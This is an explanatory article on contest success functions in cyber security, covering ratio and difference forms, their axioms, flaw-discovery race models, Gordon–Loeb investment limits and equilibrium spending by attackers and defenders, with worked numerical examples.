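# Contest success functions in cyber security: when attack effort outweighs defence effort

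## What is a contest success function?

A contest success function is a formula that gives each of two rivals' probability of winning, based on the effort both make. Economists developed such formulas to study lobbying, lawsuits, elections and wars. Information security researchers now apply them to contests between those who attack a computer system and those who defend it. The attacker wins by breaching the system, and otherwise the defender wins.

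A security manager with a budget needs to know how likely a breach is. That depends on both how much the organisation spends on protection and how much an attacker spends on breaking in. A budget of $40,000 a year may be ample against a casual teenage hacker but far too little against an intelligence service.

### The formula

Write *a* for the attack effort and *d* for the defence effort. Both have to be in the same units (money, hours of skilled work, computing time) and cover the same period. The simplest contest success function then gives the breach probability *p* as the attacker's share of all the effort in the contest:

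p = a/(a + d)

If the attacker spends $10,000 a year and the defender spends $40,000, the attacker's share of the total is 10/50, so the chance of a breach during the year is 0.2. That chance would rise to 0.5 if the defender cut spending to $10,000, and fall to 0.1 if the defender raised it to $90,000.

You can picture a contest success function as a lottery. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), a set of exercises, describes two people buying tickets for one prize. In the security example, the attacker holds ten of the fifty tickets.

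If the defender makes no effort, the formula implies that even a trivial attack is certain to succeed. If neither side makes any effort, the fraction is undefined, and economists usually set each side's chance of winning at one half, as *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) does. For a computer system that nobody is attacking, it would be more sensible to set the attacker's chance at zero.

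A dollar of attack need not do as much as a dollar of defence, so a fuller version gives each side an effectiveness weight, here *u* for attack and *w* for defence:

p = ua/(ua + wd)

If a new tool doubles the effect of each dollar the attacker spends, the attacker's weighted effort becomes 20 against the defender's 40, and the breach probability rises from one fifth to one third even though neither side spends more. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both leaves the probability unchanged. Some recent models let the weights change. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI. In its model, the attacker's investment in AI amplifies the attack whatever the defender does, and also makes any defence already in place less effective.

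The last parameter is the decisiveness *m*, an exponent on effort:

p = aᵐ/(aᵐ + dᵐ)

With *m* = 2, the probability of a breach in the running example becomes 100/(100 + 1,600), or about 0.06. That is less than a third of the probability at *m* = 1, with the same budgets. Raising *m* from 1 to 2 squares the odds of a breach, which fall from 1:4 (the ratio of the efforts) to 1:16. A higher exponent favours whichever side spends more, whether that is the attacker or the defender.

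| Decisiveness *m* | a = 10, d = 40 | a = 40, d = 40 | a = 80, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Jia and colleagues describe contests with a low exponent as noisy. As *m* falls towards zero, the outcome approaches a coin toss regardless of effort, and as *m* grows without limit, the side with the larger effort becomes certain to win. The classic Colonel Blotto game uses the second extreme. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and the bigger force wins each one. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an introduction to such games, presents the smoother formula with *m* = 1 as the better fit for decisions about security spending, where a small increase in spending shifts the odds slightly.

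Anyone who uses both weights and an exponent must state which is applied first. Suppose attack effort is 10, defence effort is 40 and *m* = 2. If the exponent applies to the weighted effort, doubling the attack weight gives 20²/(20² + 40²), or 0.2. If the weight is applied after squaring, the same doubling gives 200/(200 + 1,600), or 0.11. Both conventions are legitimate, but their weights are not comparable.

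All these versions belong to the ratio form, since *p* depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. The main alternative is the difference form, which uses the difference between the efforts instead. The case for each form depends largely on what should happen when one side makes no effort.

### Marginal effects, stakes and equilibrium

A marginal effect is the change in the breach probability from one more unit of effort by one side while the other side's effort stays fixed. In the earlier example, with *a* = 10, *d* = 40 and *m* = 1, one more unit of attack raises *p* from 0.200 to 11/51, or 0.216, a rise of about 1.6 percentage points. One more unit of defence lowers it to 10/51, or 0.196, a fall of about 0.4 points. The derivatives have about the same sizes, d/(a + d)² = 0.016 for attack and a/(a + d)² = 0.004 for defence. The attacker's next thousand dollars therefore changes the probability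 four times as much as the defender's, yet the attack still fails four times out of five. The ratio of the two marginal effects is called the marginal effort ratio, *R*. A good deal of confusion about whether attackers have the upper hand comes from conflating this ratio with the probability of a breach.

An extra unit of defence does little here because the defender already has so many. The first 10 units cut the breach probability from 1 to 0.5, the next 10 cut it to 0.33, a third 10 to 0.25 and a fourth 10 to 0.2. Economists call this diminishing returns, and when *m* is 1 or less, both sides face them from the first dollar they spend.

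Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that when *m* is above 1, each extra unit of effort adds more to a contestant's chance of winning than the one before it until that chance reaches (*m* − 1)/2*m*, and less after that. A weak attack in a decisive contest therefore achieves little for its effort. For *m* = 2, the turning point is a chance of 0.25, which an attacker facing a defence of 40 reaches with an effort of about 23. The first 10 units of attack give a 6 per cent chance of success, the second 10 add 14 percentage points, the third 16, and the fourth 14.

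How much each side will want to spend also depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the attacker's gain from a breach and *V* the defender's loss. These can differ greatly. For example, a thief who sells stolen customer records may collect a small part of what the theft costs the firm in repairs, fines and lost business. If both sides care only about average outcomes, the attacker tries to maximise the expected gain minus the cost of the attack, pB − a, and the defender tries to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of protection, pV + d.

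If *B* = 62.5 and *V* = 250, again in thousands of dollars, an attacker who spends 10 against a defender who spends 40 expects to gain 0.2 × 62.5 = 12.5, or 2.5 after subtracting the 10 spent. Spending 9 or 11 instead would reduce this net gain to about 2.48. The defender expects to lose 0.2 × 250 = 50 and pays 40, for a total of 90. Spending 39 or 41 would raise the total to about 90.02. This pair of efforts is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone. It holds because each side's last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, with the attacker's expected gain rising by 0.016 × 62.5 and the defender's expected loss falling by 0.004 × 250.

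The balance between attack and defence shifts when either side's stake changes. If the defender's loss from a breach rose to 360, the best reply to an attack of 10 would be a defence of 50. The attacker would then cut back to about 6, and the defender would have reason to adjust again. Both sides would stop adjusting only at an attack of about 8 and a defence of about 45. A contest differs from an ordinary investment problem because each side's spending changes the value of the other's.

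### From rent-seeking to information security

The formula a/(a + d) is usually named after Gordon Tullock, an American scholar of law and economics who used it in 1980 to analyse rent-seeking, the effort that firms and interest groups put into winning favours from government rather than into producing anything. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, traces the literature to Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and to Krueger's 1974 work on rent-seeking. Its opening example is an election in which each party's chance of taking office equals its share of all the advertising. Jia and colleagues point to earlier uses of the formula in Friedman's 1958 model of rival advertisers and Luce's 1959 work on how individuals choose.

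Hirshleifer's 1989 article extended the idea beyond lobbying and used the name "contest success function". He argued that military combat, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings all had the same structure, and he let the two sides value the prize differently. Skaperdas, another early user, adopted the term in 1996. He admits in a footnote to *Contest functions* that he no longer knows why, but thinks he was probably following Hirshleifer.

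Contest success functions were applied to information security a decade later. Models of security spending at the time mostly took the threat as given. In the best known, published by Gordon and Loeb in 2002, a firm decides how much to spend on protection, but no attacker reacts to its decision. Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, objected that real attackers adapt, and used the ratio formula from the economics of conflict to model firms and intruders responding to each other. By Hausken's account, nobody had done this in the security literature before.

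In Hausken's simplest model the attacker's budget is still fixed, and each firm picks its best reply. The numbers above fit this model. A firm with an asset worth 250 that faces an attack of 10 should spend 40. As the attack grows the firm should spend more, up to 62.5 against an attack of 62.5, a quarter of the asset's value. Beyond that point it should spend less, and against an attack of 250 or more it should spend nothing, because protection would cost more than it saved. A model with a fixed threat cannot show spending fall in response to a stronger attacker, because it holds the attacker's strength constant.

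The same expression is used today, sometimes with a different meaning. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) writes the breach probability of a firm that adopts AI as α/(α + d), where α is how widely the firm has deployed AI, and therefore how much it has exposed, rather than an attacker's effort. It helps to check what the letters stand for before comparing results.

*A Review of Attacker-Defender Games and Cyber Security* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2024) covers 132 works, 57 of which have exactly one defender and one attacker. The rest add more firms, more hackers, or a regulator who coordinates them. Contest success functions are only one tool in this literature, which also covers airport screening, the jamming of wireless networks, the stockpiling of software flaws still unknown to vendors, and board games for training staff. Much of the literature drops the worked example's unstated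 assumption that each side knows the other's effort and stakes. Attackers often cannot tell what a system holds or how well its owner protects it, and defenders often do not know who is attacking.

Evidence for these models is limited. The review calls for testing them in experiments and real settings, and a year later *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) still described combining theory with data as an ongoing challenge.

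### What the two numbers leave out

The variable *d* has to represent everything the defender does. Hausken's list includes hiring experts, installing firewalls, encrypting data, controlling access and building systems that detect intruders. Hackers of every kind are likewise represented as one agent with one budget. Economists make the same simplification in other fields. Jia and colleagues note that a sports team's "effort" comes from players, coaches and managers working together, and that military effort comes from soldiers and weapons. The simplification is harmless as long as more money buys more of a sensible mixture of measures, but it hides a great deal when one well-chosen measure matters more than the total effort.

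In one of Hausken's examples, an attacker owns a tool that tries every possible 16-digit password, and the firm makes the tool worthless by no longer using such passwords. Hausken suggests recording this in one of three ways: the attacker has become less efficient, has a smaller budget, or has lost part of that budget outright. In the formula, it can only appear as a lower *u* or a smaller *a*. The firm may have spent very little on the change, so *d* would hardly move, and someone who looked only at the two budgets would miss an important event.

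The output of a contest success function is a probability, so a firm with a breach probability of 0.2 could still be breached next week. Among a hundred firms in the same position, about twenty should suffer a breach. A single firm observes only whether it was breached, which is very weak evidence about whether 0.2 was the right figure.

Hirshleifer allows *p* to mean either the chance of taking the whole prize or the share of the prize taken. Hausken's 2006 model uses the share, so a firm that puts in 40 against an attacker's 10 keeps four fifths of its asset. Both readings give the same average loss, since a one-in-five chance of losing 250 and a certain loss of a fifth of 250 both come to 50. The difference still matters to a firm that could absorb a loss of 50 but would go bankrupt if it lost 250.

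## Why use this formula for the chance of a breach?

Nothing about how computers work implies that the chance of a breach equals a/(a + d). Critics of contest theory raise the same objection to every use of the formula. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, report that these critics consider it a black box and see no obvious reason why one expression should govern both wars and sports matches.

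Jia and colleagues sort economists' justifications for the formula into four kinds: those that derive it from axioms, from random noise in each side's performance, from the aims of somebody who designs the contest, or from a detailed model of how a winner emerges. The design argument does not apply to hacking because nobody chooses the rule by which hackers succeed, whereas a government can choose the rule by which lobbyists win favours. The axioms are more general, and the most natural detailed model for hacking is a race to find the same flaw.

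### The axioms

An axiomatic argument lists properties that a sensible formula should have, then proves that only one family of formulas has them all. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for both the ratio form and the difference form. The two share these assumptions:

- The contestants' chances of winning are never negative and add up to 1.
- More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers everybody else's.
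- Only effort counts, so if two contestants swap efforts they also swap chances (anonymity).
- The odds between any two contestants do not depend on what a third one does, or on whether there is a third one (independence from irrelevant alternatives).

Together these imply that each contestant's chance is its share of a total, which for an attacker is f(a)/(f(a) + f(d)), where f is some increasing function of effort. The form of f depends on one further assumption. If multiplying every effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, a property called scale invariance, then multiplying an effort by a given number must multiply f by a fixed factor, whatever the initial effort. The only continuous functions that do this are powers, f(x) = xᵐ, which give the ratio form. If instead adding the same amount to every effort leaves the chances unchanged, f must be an exponential, which gives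 the difference form.

Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, dropped the anonymity assumption but kept the rest of the argument for the ratio form. The two sides' efforts can then have different effectiveness weights, so the chance of a breach is uaᵐ/(uaᵐ + wdᵐ). Both sides must still have the same exponent, because otherwise scaling both efforts by the same factor would change the odds.

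The assumption that the chances add up to 1 holds for hacking by definition once the modeller fixes a period, such as a year, because a firm either suffers a breach in that period or does not. A win for the defender must then include years in which the attacker ran out of time as well as years in which the attacker tried and failed. The assumption that more effort helps is usually true, but not always. In Hausken's password example, once the firm stops using the kind of password that the attacker's tool can guess, running the tool for longer does not help the attacker.

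The anonymity axiom is hard to justify here. It implies that equal spending by attacker and defender gives an even chance of a breach, but there is no reason why a dollar spent protecting a hospital's network should exactly offset a dollar spent attacking it. A model of hacking therefore needs Clark and Riis's version of the formula, which weights each side's spending separately.

The independence axiom is a bigger problem. If two criminal gangs attack one firm, a clumsy attempt by one can put the firm on alert and worsen the other's odds against it, which the axiom rules out. Both gangs might also get in, but the axioms describe a contest with one prize and one winner.

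A worse problem is that independence imposes no restriction when one attacker faces one defender, because there are no other contestants. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the proofs need at least three contestants, and that Blavatskyy had already published counterexamples to both Skaperdas's theorem and Riis and Clark's for two contestants. Scale invariance then implies only that the breach probability is some function of the ratio a/d.

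One example is the General Lotto game, a relative of Colonel Blotto in which each commander randomises and has to stay within budget only on average. The weaker side's expected share of the prizes is half the ratio of its budget to the stronger side's, by the formulas in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*. An attacker with 10 against a defender with 40 would get 0.125, instead of the 0.20 given by the ratio form. This rule is scale invariant and satisfies every axiom on the list that applies to two contestants. The axioms therefore support the ratio form for a single attacker only if the modeller believes that the same formula would still hold with more attackers.

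Scale invariance means that a breach stays equally likely when both sides double their spending, which is a claim about hacking and not just about units. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages call the property desirable for efforts measured in money or military units. But the difference form also gives the same chance of a breach in any unit, provided that its coefficient is converted too, for example from 0.04 per thousand dollars to 0.00004 per dollar. Jia and colleagues suspect that the ratio form is popular because scale invariance is mathematically convenient. They add that economists use the logistic difference form less because many models built on it have no equilibrium in which each side picks a single level of effort.

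### A race for the same flaw

A better reason to use the formula would be that it follows from how breaches happen. Suppose an attacker and a defender are both looking for the one flaw in a program that would let the attacker in. If the defender finds it first, they fix it and the attack fails.

Let the attacker find the flaw at a constant rate of *x* per year. This means that in any short interval dt during which the attacker is still searching, the chance of success is x·dt. The time to discovery then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that the attacker is still searching after *t* years is exp(−xt). Let the defender search independently at a rate of *y*. For the attacker to win at time *t*, neither side can have found the flaw before then, which has probability exp(−(x + y)t), and the attacker must find it at that moment, which has probability x·dt. Adding up over all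 possible times gives

p = ∫₀^∞ x·exp(−(x + y)t) dt = x/(x + y)

If an attacker would take a year on average (*x* = 1) and the defender would take three months (*y* = 4), the attacker wins the race one time in five.

The race gives the parameters of the contest success function a concrete meaning. If each side's rate is proportional to its effort, so that x = ua and y = wd, the race gives the weighted formula from the previous section, and *u* is the number of discoveries per year that one unit of attack effort would bring. Rates are proportional to effort when searchers work independently, because ten people then find the flaw at ten times the rate of one. In a race, the exponent *m*, or decisiveness, measures the returns to putting more people on the search. It falls below 1 if colleagues duplicate each other's work and doubling the staff less than doubles the rate.

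Most races also have a deadline. The owner may plan to replace the program in *T* years, after which the flaw is worthless. The attacker now has to beat both the defender and the calendar, so the sum over possible times stops at *T*:

p = x/(x + y) × (1 − exp(−(x + y)T))

With *x* = 1, *y* = 4 and a deadline of three months (*T* = 0.25), the second factor is 0.71 and the breach probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.14. The defender finds the flaw first with probability 0.57, and nobody finds it in time with probability 0.29. The deadline breaks scale invariance because when both sides search faster, one of them is more likely to find the flaw in time. It also means that an undefended system is no longer certain to be breached. With *y* = 0, the attacker succeeds within three months only 22 per cent of the time.

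If the replacement date is random, arriving at a rate of *r* per year, replacement becomes a third competitor in the race and the attacker wins with probability x/(x + y + r). If the owner replaces the system once a year on average, *r* = 1 and the probability is 1/6, or about 0.17. Jia and colleagues describe an expression of the same form in Baye and Hoppe's work on patent races, where the extra term is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

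*The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) uses a race of this kind to study whether publishing a program's source code helps its attackers or its defenders more. In each round, say a day, each side draws a ball from its own urn, where one black ball stands for the flaw. The first side to draw black wins, and a tie goes to the attackers because a rough exploit is quicker to release than a tested patch. If the attackers' chance of drawing black in each round is *g* and the defenders' is *h*, the attackers win with probability g/(g + h − gh).

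When both chances are small, the product gh is negligible and the urn model reduces approximately to the ratio form. In one example, 500 attackers face 15,630 defenders of equal skill, each with one chance in 100,000 per round. The urn model gives the attackers a 3.3 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw first, and the ratio 500/16,130 gives 3.1 per cent.

Härtig and colleagues also find that the attackers' chance of winning never falls below *g*, however many defenders join the search, and they take this as proof that perfect security is out of reach in any realistic case. The bound comes largely from the tie rule, which gives the attackers every round in which both sides succeed. If the rounds last a minute instead of a day, *g* becomes tiny and the bound almost disappears. In the continuous race, a fast enough defender can make the probability of a breach arbitrarily low.

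The breach probability does have a lower bound if a fix takes time to reach users. If it takes *L* years, and an attacker who finds the flaw in the meantime still gets in, the breach probability is 1 − exp(−xL) × y/(x + y). A delay of one month raises the probability in the example from 0.20 to 0.26, and even a defender who finds the flaw instantly cannot get it below 0.08. Härtig and colleagues were right that hiring more searchers can reduce the risk only so far, but that limit depends on how quickly patches reach users.

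The race model assumes that each side finds flaws at a constant rate and independently of the other, and both assumptions are weak. A searcher who remembers where he has already looked should speed up over time. On the other hand, a flaw that has survived years of searching is probably hard to find, so an outsider's estimate of the rate would fall. Independence fails whenever one side's discovery helps the other. Härtig and colleagues cite research that generates exploits automatically by comparing a program before and after a patch, so a defender who finds and patches a flaw first can still reveal it to the attacker. Many breaches also involve no race, such as when an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, because the two sides aren't searching for the same flaw.

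### Zero effort and the difference form

Hirshleifer objected that the ratio form assumes a side making no effort is certain to lose everything, even to a trivial opponent. He thought this was false of real conflicts, where a nation that surrenders without a fight usually keeps something because the victor has to spend money finding and carrying off the spoils. Peace also cannot be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because when neither side makes any effort, the smallest effort by either would raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty.

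His alternative is the difference form. With separate coefficients for attack and defence, the breach probability is

p = 1/(1 + exp(k_D·d − k_A·a))

Hirshleifer used a single coefficient *k* for both sides, whereas this formula uses k_A for attack and k_D for defence. Each extra unit of attack multiplies the odds of a breach by exp(k_A), and each extra unit of defence divides them by exp(k_D). In the ratio form, the odds respond to percentage changes in effort instead.

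For a fair comparison, both coefficients are set to 0.046, which gives the same breach probability as before, 0.20, when an attack of 10 meets a defence of 40. If the defender spends nothing, the probability is now 0.61 instead of 1. That seems an improvement, but the formula also gives a probability of 0.14 when there is no attack at all and the defence is 40. Hirshleifer's argument about surrender makes sense for a defender, who owns something, but not for an attacker who makes no attempt.

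The difference form is still usable if *a* counts only the effort aimed at this particular firm, excluding the automated scanning that every machine on the internet receives. When *a* is zero, nobody has singled out the firm, but a breach remains possible. The modeller should add a constant to the exponent to set this background risk at a realistic level. Without the constant, the formula gives a firm that spends nothing on defence a one-half chance of a breach when *a* is zero.

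Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit idealised battles, with uniform terrain, full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors. Hacking fits the difference form by that test, because intruders rarely know a network's layout in advance and an offline backup is a refuge.

His other argument applies less well to cyber security. He wanted extra effort to matter most when the two forces are equal, as military experience suggests, and the logistic curve is steepest there. But equal spending on attack and defence does not make the two sides equally strong. With separate coefficients, the curve is steepest wherever the breach probability is one half, and an attacker with a lower chance than that gets increasing returns to effort.

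The choice of formula can also depend on how luck affects the contest. Jia and colleagues assume that each side's performance depends on its effort and some random noise, and that the better performance wins. If the noise multiplies effort and follows an exponential distribution, the chance of a breach is a/(a + d). If the noise is added to effort and follows an extreme value distribution, the chance takes the logistic difference form. Multiplicative noise seems to describe a search for flaws better, since a good idea about where to look helps a team of fifty more than it helps one person. Additive noise would suit an attack that depends on a single accident, such as an administrator leaving a system unprotected, which helps a small intruder as much as a large one.

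Cubel and Sanchez-Pages point out that the logistic form is the ratio form with each effort replaced by its exponential. Their own difference form differs more from the ratio form. For two contestants it is p = ½ + ½(h(a) − h(d)), cut off at 0 and 1, where *h* is an increasing function of effort. A side that is far enough behind has no chance of winning, which neither of the other forms allows once both sides make some effort. Between the cut-offs, however, an extra unit of defence lowers the breach probability by the same amount whoever is attacking, and few security managers would accept that a new firewall helps as much against an intelligence service as against an amateur.

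### Head starts and warm-up costs

A head start, which is a constant that counts towards a contestant's chances without any effort, can also fix the ratio form at zero. Each side's term becomes b + uaᵐ instead of uaᵐ, with its own value of *b*.

Economists had used such constants for years without much justification, and Yu supplies axioms for them. Scale invariance rules out head starts, because a fixed bonus matters less as efforts grow. Yu replaces scale invariance with a weaker condition, which concerns the proportion by which each rival's effort cuts the other's chance, compared with making no effort. Only the ratio of these two proportions has to stay the same when all the efforts grow in proportion. The proof again needs three or more contestants.

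Yu also identifies an implicit assumption in the older axioms, that a contestant who does nothing might as well be absent. In hacking, this is true of the attacker, but a defender who does nothing still owns a system with whatever protection it came with, such as encryption that the manufacturer switched on by default. That suggests giving a head start to the defender alone. With a head start of 10, the attacker's chance in the running example is 10/(10 + 40 + 10), or about 0.17, and the same attack on an undefended system succeeds half the time. The random replacement date in the race also gave 0.17, because it too lowers the attacker's chance by adding a term to the denominator that doesn't depend on either side's effort.

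A head start can also represent effort that the modeller has chosen not to count. In James Bono's *The Adversarial Discount*, *a* and *d* measure only investment in AI, and when both are zero the breach probability equals a baseline that represents conventional hacking. Bono bases this function on Skaperdas's axioms, but it does not follow from them, because they require each side's term to depend only on its own effort, and in Bono's function the attacker's investment also shrinks the defender's term. Both investments are pure numbers that measure how intensively each side uses AI, so anyone who wants to use dollars in the formula must first decide how many dollars buy one unit of intensity.

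Attackers may be able to see protection that is already in place, a drawback that the formula with *b* leaves out. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* examines a contest over several targets in which the larger force always wins and one side places part of its budget in advance, where the other side can see it. A unit placed this way protects less than a unit held back, because the opponent can plan around it. A defender who relies entirely on visible protection loses everything to an attacker whose budget is at least as large.

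Guan and Zhuang dealt with the opposite problem in functions with a "warm-up" effect, where early spending achieves little. A firm that buys software to record suspicious activity gains almost nothing until it also hires somebody to read the records. A crude model of this subtracts a set-up cost from the defence. If the first 10 units achieve nothing, a defence of 40 works like one of 30, and the breach probability in the example is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. A decisiveness above 1 has a similar but smoother effect.

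### What each form commits a modeller to

The table compares five versions for the same attacker and defender. In the race, ten units of effort produce one expected discovery a year. The last column gives the marginal effort ratio *R*.

| Form | p with a = 10, d = 0 | p with a = 0, d = 40 | p with a = 10, d = 40 | R with a = 10, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, *m* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 4 |
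| Ratio, defence head start of 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Ratio, defence set-up cost of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Race with a three-month deadline | 0.22 | 0 | 0.14 | 9 |
| Difference, both *k* = 0.046 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1 |

The breach probabilities for the full contest range only from 0.14 to 0.25, while *R* ranges from 1 to 9. The race has the lowest breach probability and the highest *R*. Extra defence has little effect in such a short time because the deadline would have stopped many of the same attacks anyway.

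In the plain ratio form, *R* is d/a whatever the weights and the exponent, since these affect both marginal effects equally. Using this form therefore assumes that the side spending less gets more from its next unit. In the difference form, *R* is k_A/k_D at every level of spending, so the same side always has the advantage at the margin. Both results come from the choice of formula rather than from evidence about hacking, so a modeller who reports a value of *R* should say which form produced it.

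The race with a deadline is the best choice for a contest over undiscovered software flaws, because its parameters are rates and dates that somebody could in principle observe. It requires the modeller to state a period and assume a constant rate of search. A difference form with an added constant is more natural for the yearly risk of a firm that faces constant background attacks, provided the modeller accepts that another $10,000 of defence divides the odds of a breach by the same factor for a corner shop as for a bank. The plain ratio form suits cases where both sides already spend substantial amounts and no deadline is near. It is least reliable for a firm that spends almost nothing, because it predicts that any attacker who spends much more than the firm will almost certainly succeed, even if the attacker spends only a few hundred dollars.

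## How much do both sides spend, and how likely is a breach then?

Each of these formulas takes both sides' spending as inputs, and in practice each side chooses how much to spend. In the simplest case, a firm chooses its protection budget against a fixed threat.

### A defender facing a fixed threat

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Let p₀ be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, and p(d) the chance if it spends an extra *d*. As before, the firm minimises p(d)V + d, so its last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite sum eliminates it. If an attack is not certain, they multiply the loss by the chance of one.

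They worked out the answer for two families of functions:

p(d) = p₀/(1 + cd)^β and p(d) = p₀^(1 + cd)

Here *c* measures how much protection a dollar buys, and β is at least 1. With β = 1, p₀ = 1 and c = 1/a, the first family becomes a/(a + d), so the simplest ratio form with a fixed attack is a Gordon–Loeb function. In the second family each dollar cuts the remaining risk by a constant percentage, and that percentage is tiny when p₀ is close to 1. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with a loss of $400,000 and *c* = 0.00001 per dollar, the firm should protect only information with a p₀ between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range there is too little risk to remove, and above it removing the risk costs too much.

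In both families, the best level of spending is never more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss p₀V, and it is often much less. For the ratio form with *m* = 1, the maximum is 25 per cent. Hausken's firm spent that share against an attack of 62.5, but only 16 per cent against an attack of 10.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, report that Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds whenever p(d) is log-convex, meaning that the percentage by which an extra dollar cuts the remaining risk never rises as spending grows.

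The reason takes only a few lines. Let d* be the best level of spending and *r* the proportional cut in risk from the last dollar. That dollar has to save exactly one dollar, so r·p(d*)·V = 1. Every earlier dollar cut the risk by at least the same proportion, so p(d*) is at most p₀·exp(−rd*). Combining the two gives

d*/(p₀V) ≤ rd*·exp(−rd*)

and x·exp(−x) is never larger than 1/e, whatever the value of x.

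Hausken found the first counterexamples, most of which drop the assumption of diminishing returns. In one of them, early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more, as in the ratio form with *m* = 2. Suppose the attack in that form is fixed at 10. A firm that would lose 19 from a breach should spend nothing, while a firm that would lose 21 should spend about 10.5, half its expected loss. The best spending jumps from zero to 10 when the loss reaches 20, because smaller amounts cost more than they save.

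*On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) shows that optimal spending can exceed Gordon and Loeb's ceiling under their own assumptions. It sets the breach probability at p₀(1 − d/D)ⁿ, where *D* is the price of complete protection. Optimal spending can then reach ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1) of the expected loss, which approaches one half as *n* falls to 2 and the whole loss as *n* falls to 1. When *n* is close to 1, each dollar reduces the breach probability by almost the same amount, so a firm that has reason to buy any protection should buy nearly complete protection.

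Gordon and Loeb's assumptions don't allow complete protection, so Willemson replaces the end of the curve with a thin tail that never reaches zero. Willemson claims only the 50 per cent figure under the original assumptions, because for *n* below 2 the curve's second derivative is not continuous at *D*. But the tail replaces that part of the curve, so the original assumptions seem to allow figures close to 100 per cent too.

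The 37 per cent rule therefore holds only for certain curves, and a firm needs data to know which curve it faces. A firm that can eliminate a vulnerability by buying one product may be right to spend well over 37 per cent of its expected loss.

### A firm that creates its own exposure

With a fixed attack *a* and *m* = 1, the best defence satisfies (a + d)² = aV. The breach probability is then

p = √(a/V)

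so it depends only on the size of the attack relative to the loss. This explains a surprising result in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, where α, the extent of a firm's AI deployment, takes the place of the attack. The loss from a breach is λαθ, where θ is the capability of the AI and λ measures how costly breaches are for this kind of firm. Substituting these gives

p = √(α/(λαθ)) = 1/√(λθ)

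and α cancels. Doubling the deployment doubles the firm's exposure, which on its own would multiply the breach probability by √2. It also doubles the loss from a breach, which gives the firm a reason to defend itself better and on its own would divide the probability by √2. Security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1), so it doubles as well. Wider deployment makes the firm pay more for the same chance of a breach.

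The paper sets λ from IBM's 2024 figures on the cost of a data breach. With θ = 2, healthcare has λθ = 4, so a healthcare firm buys one unit of defence for each unit of deployment and has a breach probability of 0.50 at any scale. Retail, where breaches cost about a third as much, has a probability of 0.84. These numbers refer only to the extra exposure that AI creates, and their level depends on the choice of units. The ordering is more informative. The firm with more to lose is less likely to be breached because it defends itself more. If λθ is 1 or less, defence is not worth its cost, and the formula gives a probability of 1.

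The cancellation occurs only if exposure and loss grow at the same rate. The paper also considers firms whose exposure grows faster than their deployment. If exposure grows as α to the power 1.5, doubling the deployment raises the breach probability by 19 per cent, even if the firm adjusts its defence optimally. The cancellation would also fail if every AI agent had access to the same customer database, because adding agents would create more ways in without adding much to the loss.

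The model leaves out the attacker's decision about whether to attack. A real thief would put more effort into attacking a firm with more AI, because that firm also has more to steal.

### When both sides choose

Here the attacker and the defender choose their spending at the same time, without seeing each other's budget, and each pays one dollar per unit of effort. Ebel and Mitra instead study a defender who moves first, and find that the best defence is then generally larger than in the Gordon–Loeb model.

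With p = a/(a + d) and the same aims as before, each side stops when its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

Bd/(a + d)² = 1 for the attacker

Va/(a + d)² = 1 for the defender

The left-hand sides must be equal, so Bd = Va, and the efforts are in the same ratio as the stakes: a/d = B/V. The breach probability follows immediately:

p = B/(B + V)

Putting this back into the two conditions gives a = p(1 − p)B and d = p(1 − p)V, so both sides spend the same fraction of what they have at stake.

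Suppose the attacker would gain 100 from a breach and the defender would lose 300, in thousands of dollars. The breach probability is 100/400 = 0.25, and each side spends 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 of its stake, which is 18.75 for the attacker and 56.25 for the defender. The attacker expects to gain 25, or 6.25 after subtracting what it spends. The defender expects to lose 75 from breaches and spends 56.25 on protection whether or not a breach occurs, so protection makes up about 43% of its total expected cost of 131.25.

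Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, worked out how spending in such contests changes with the stakes. Both sides spend more when the prize becomes more valuable to the underdog, which in this example is the attacker. When it becomes more valuable to the favourite, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less. If *B* rises from 100 to 150, attack spending rises to 33 and defence spending to 67. If *V* rises from 300 to 400 instead, defence spending rises to 64 but attack spending falls to 16, because the defender will now spend more to win.

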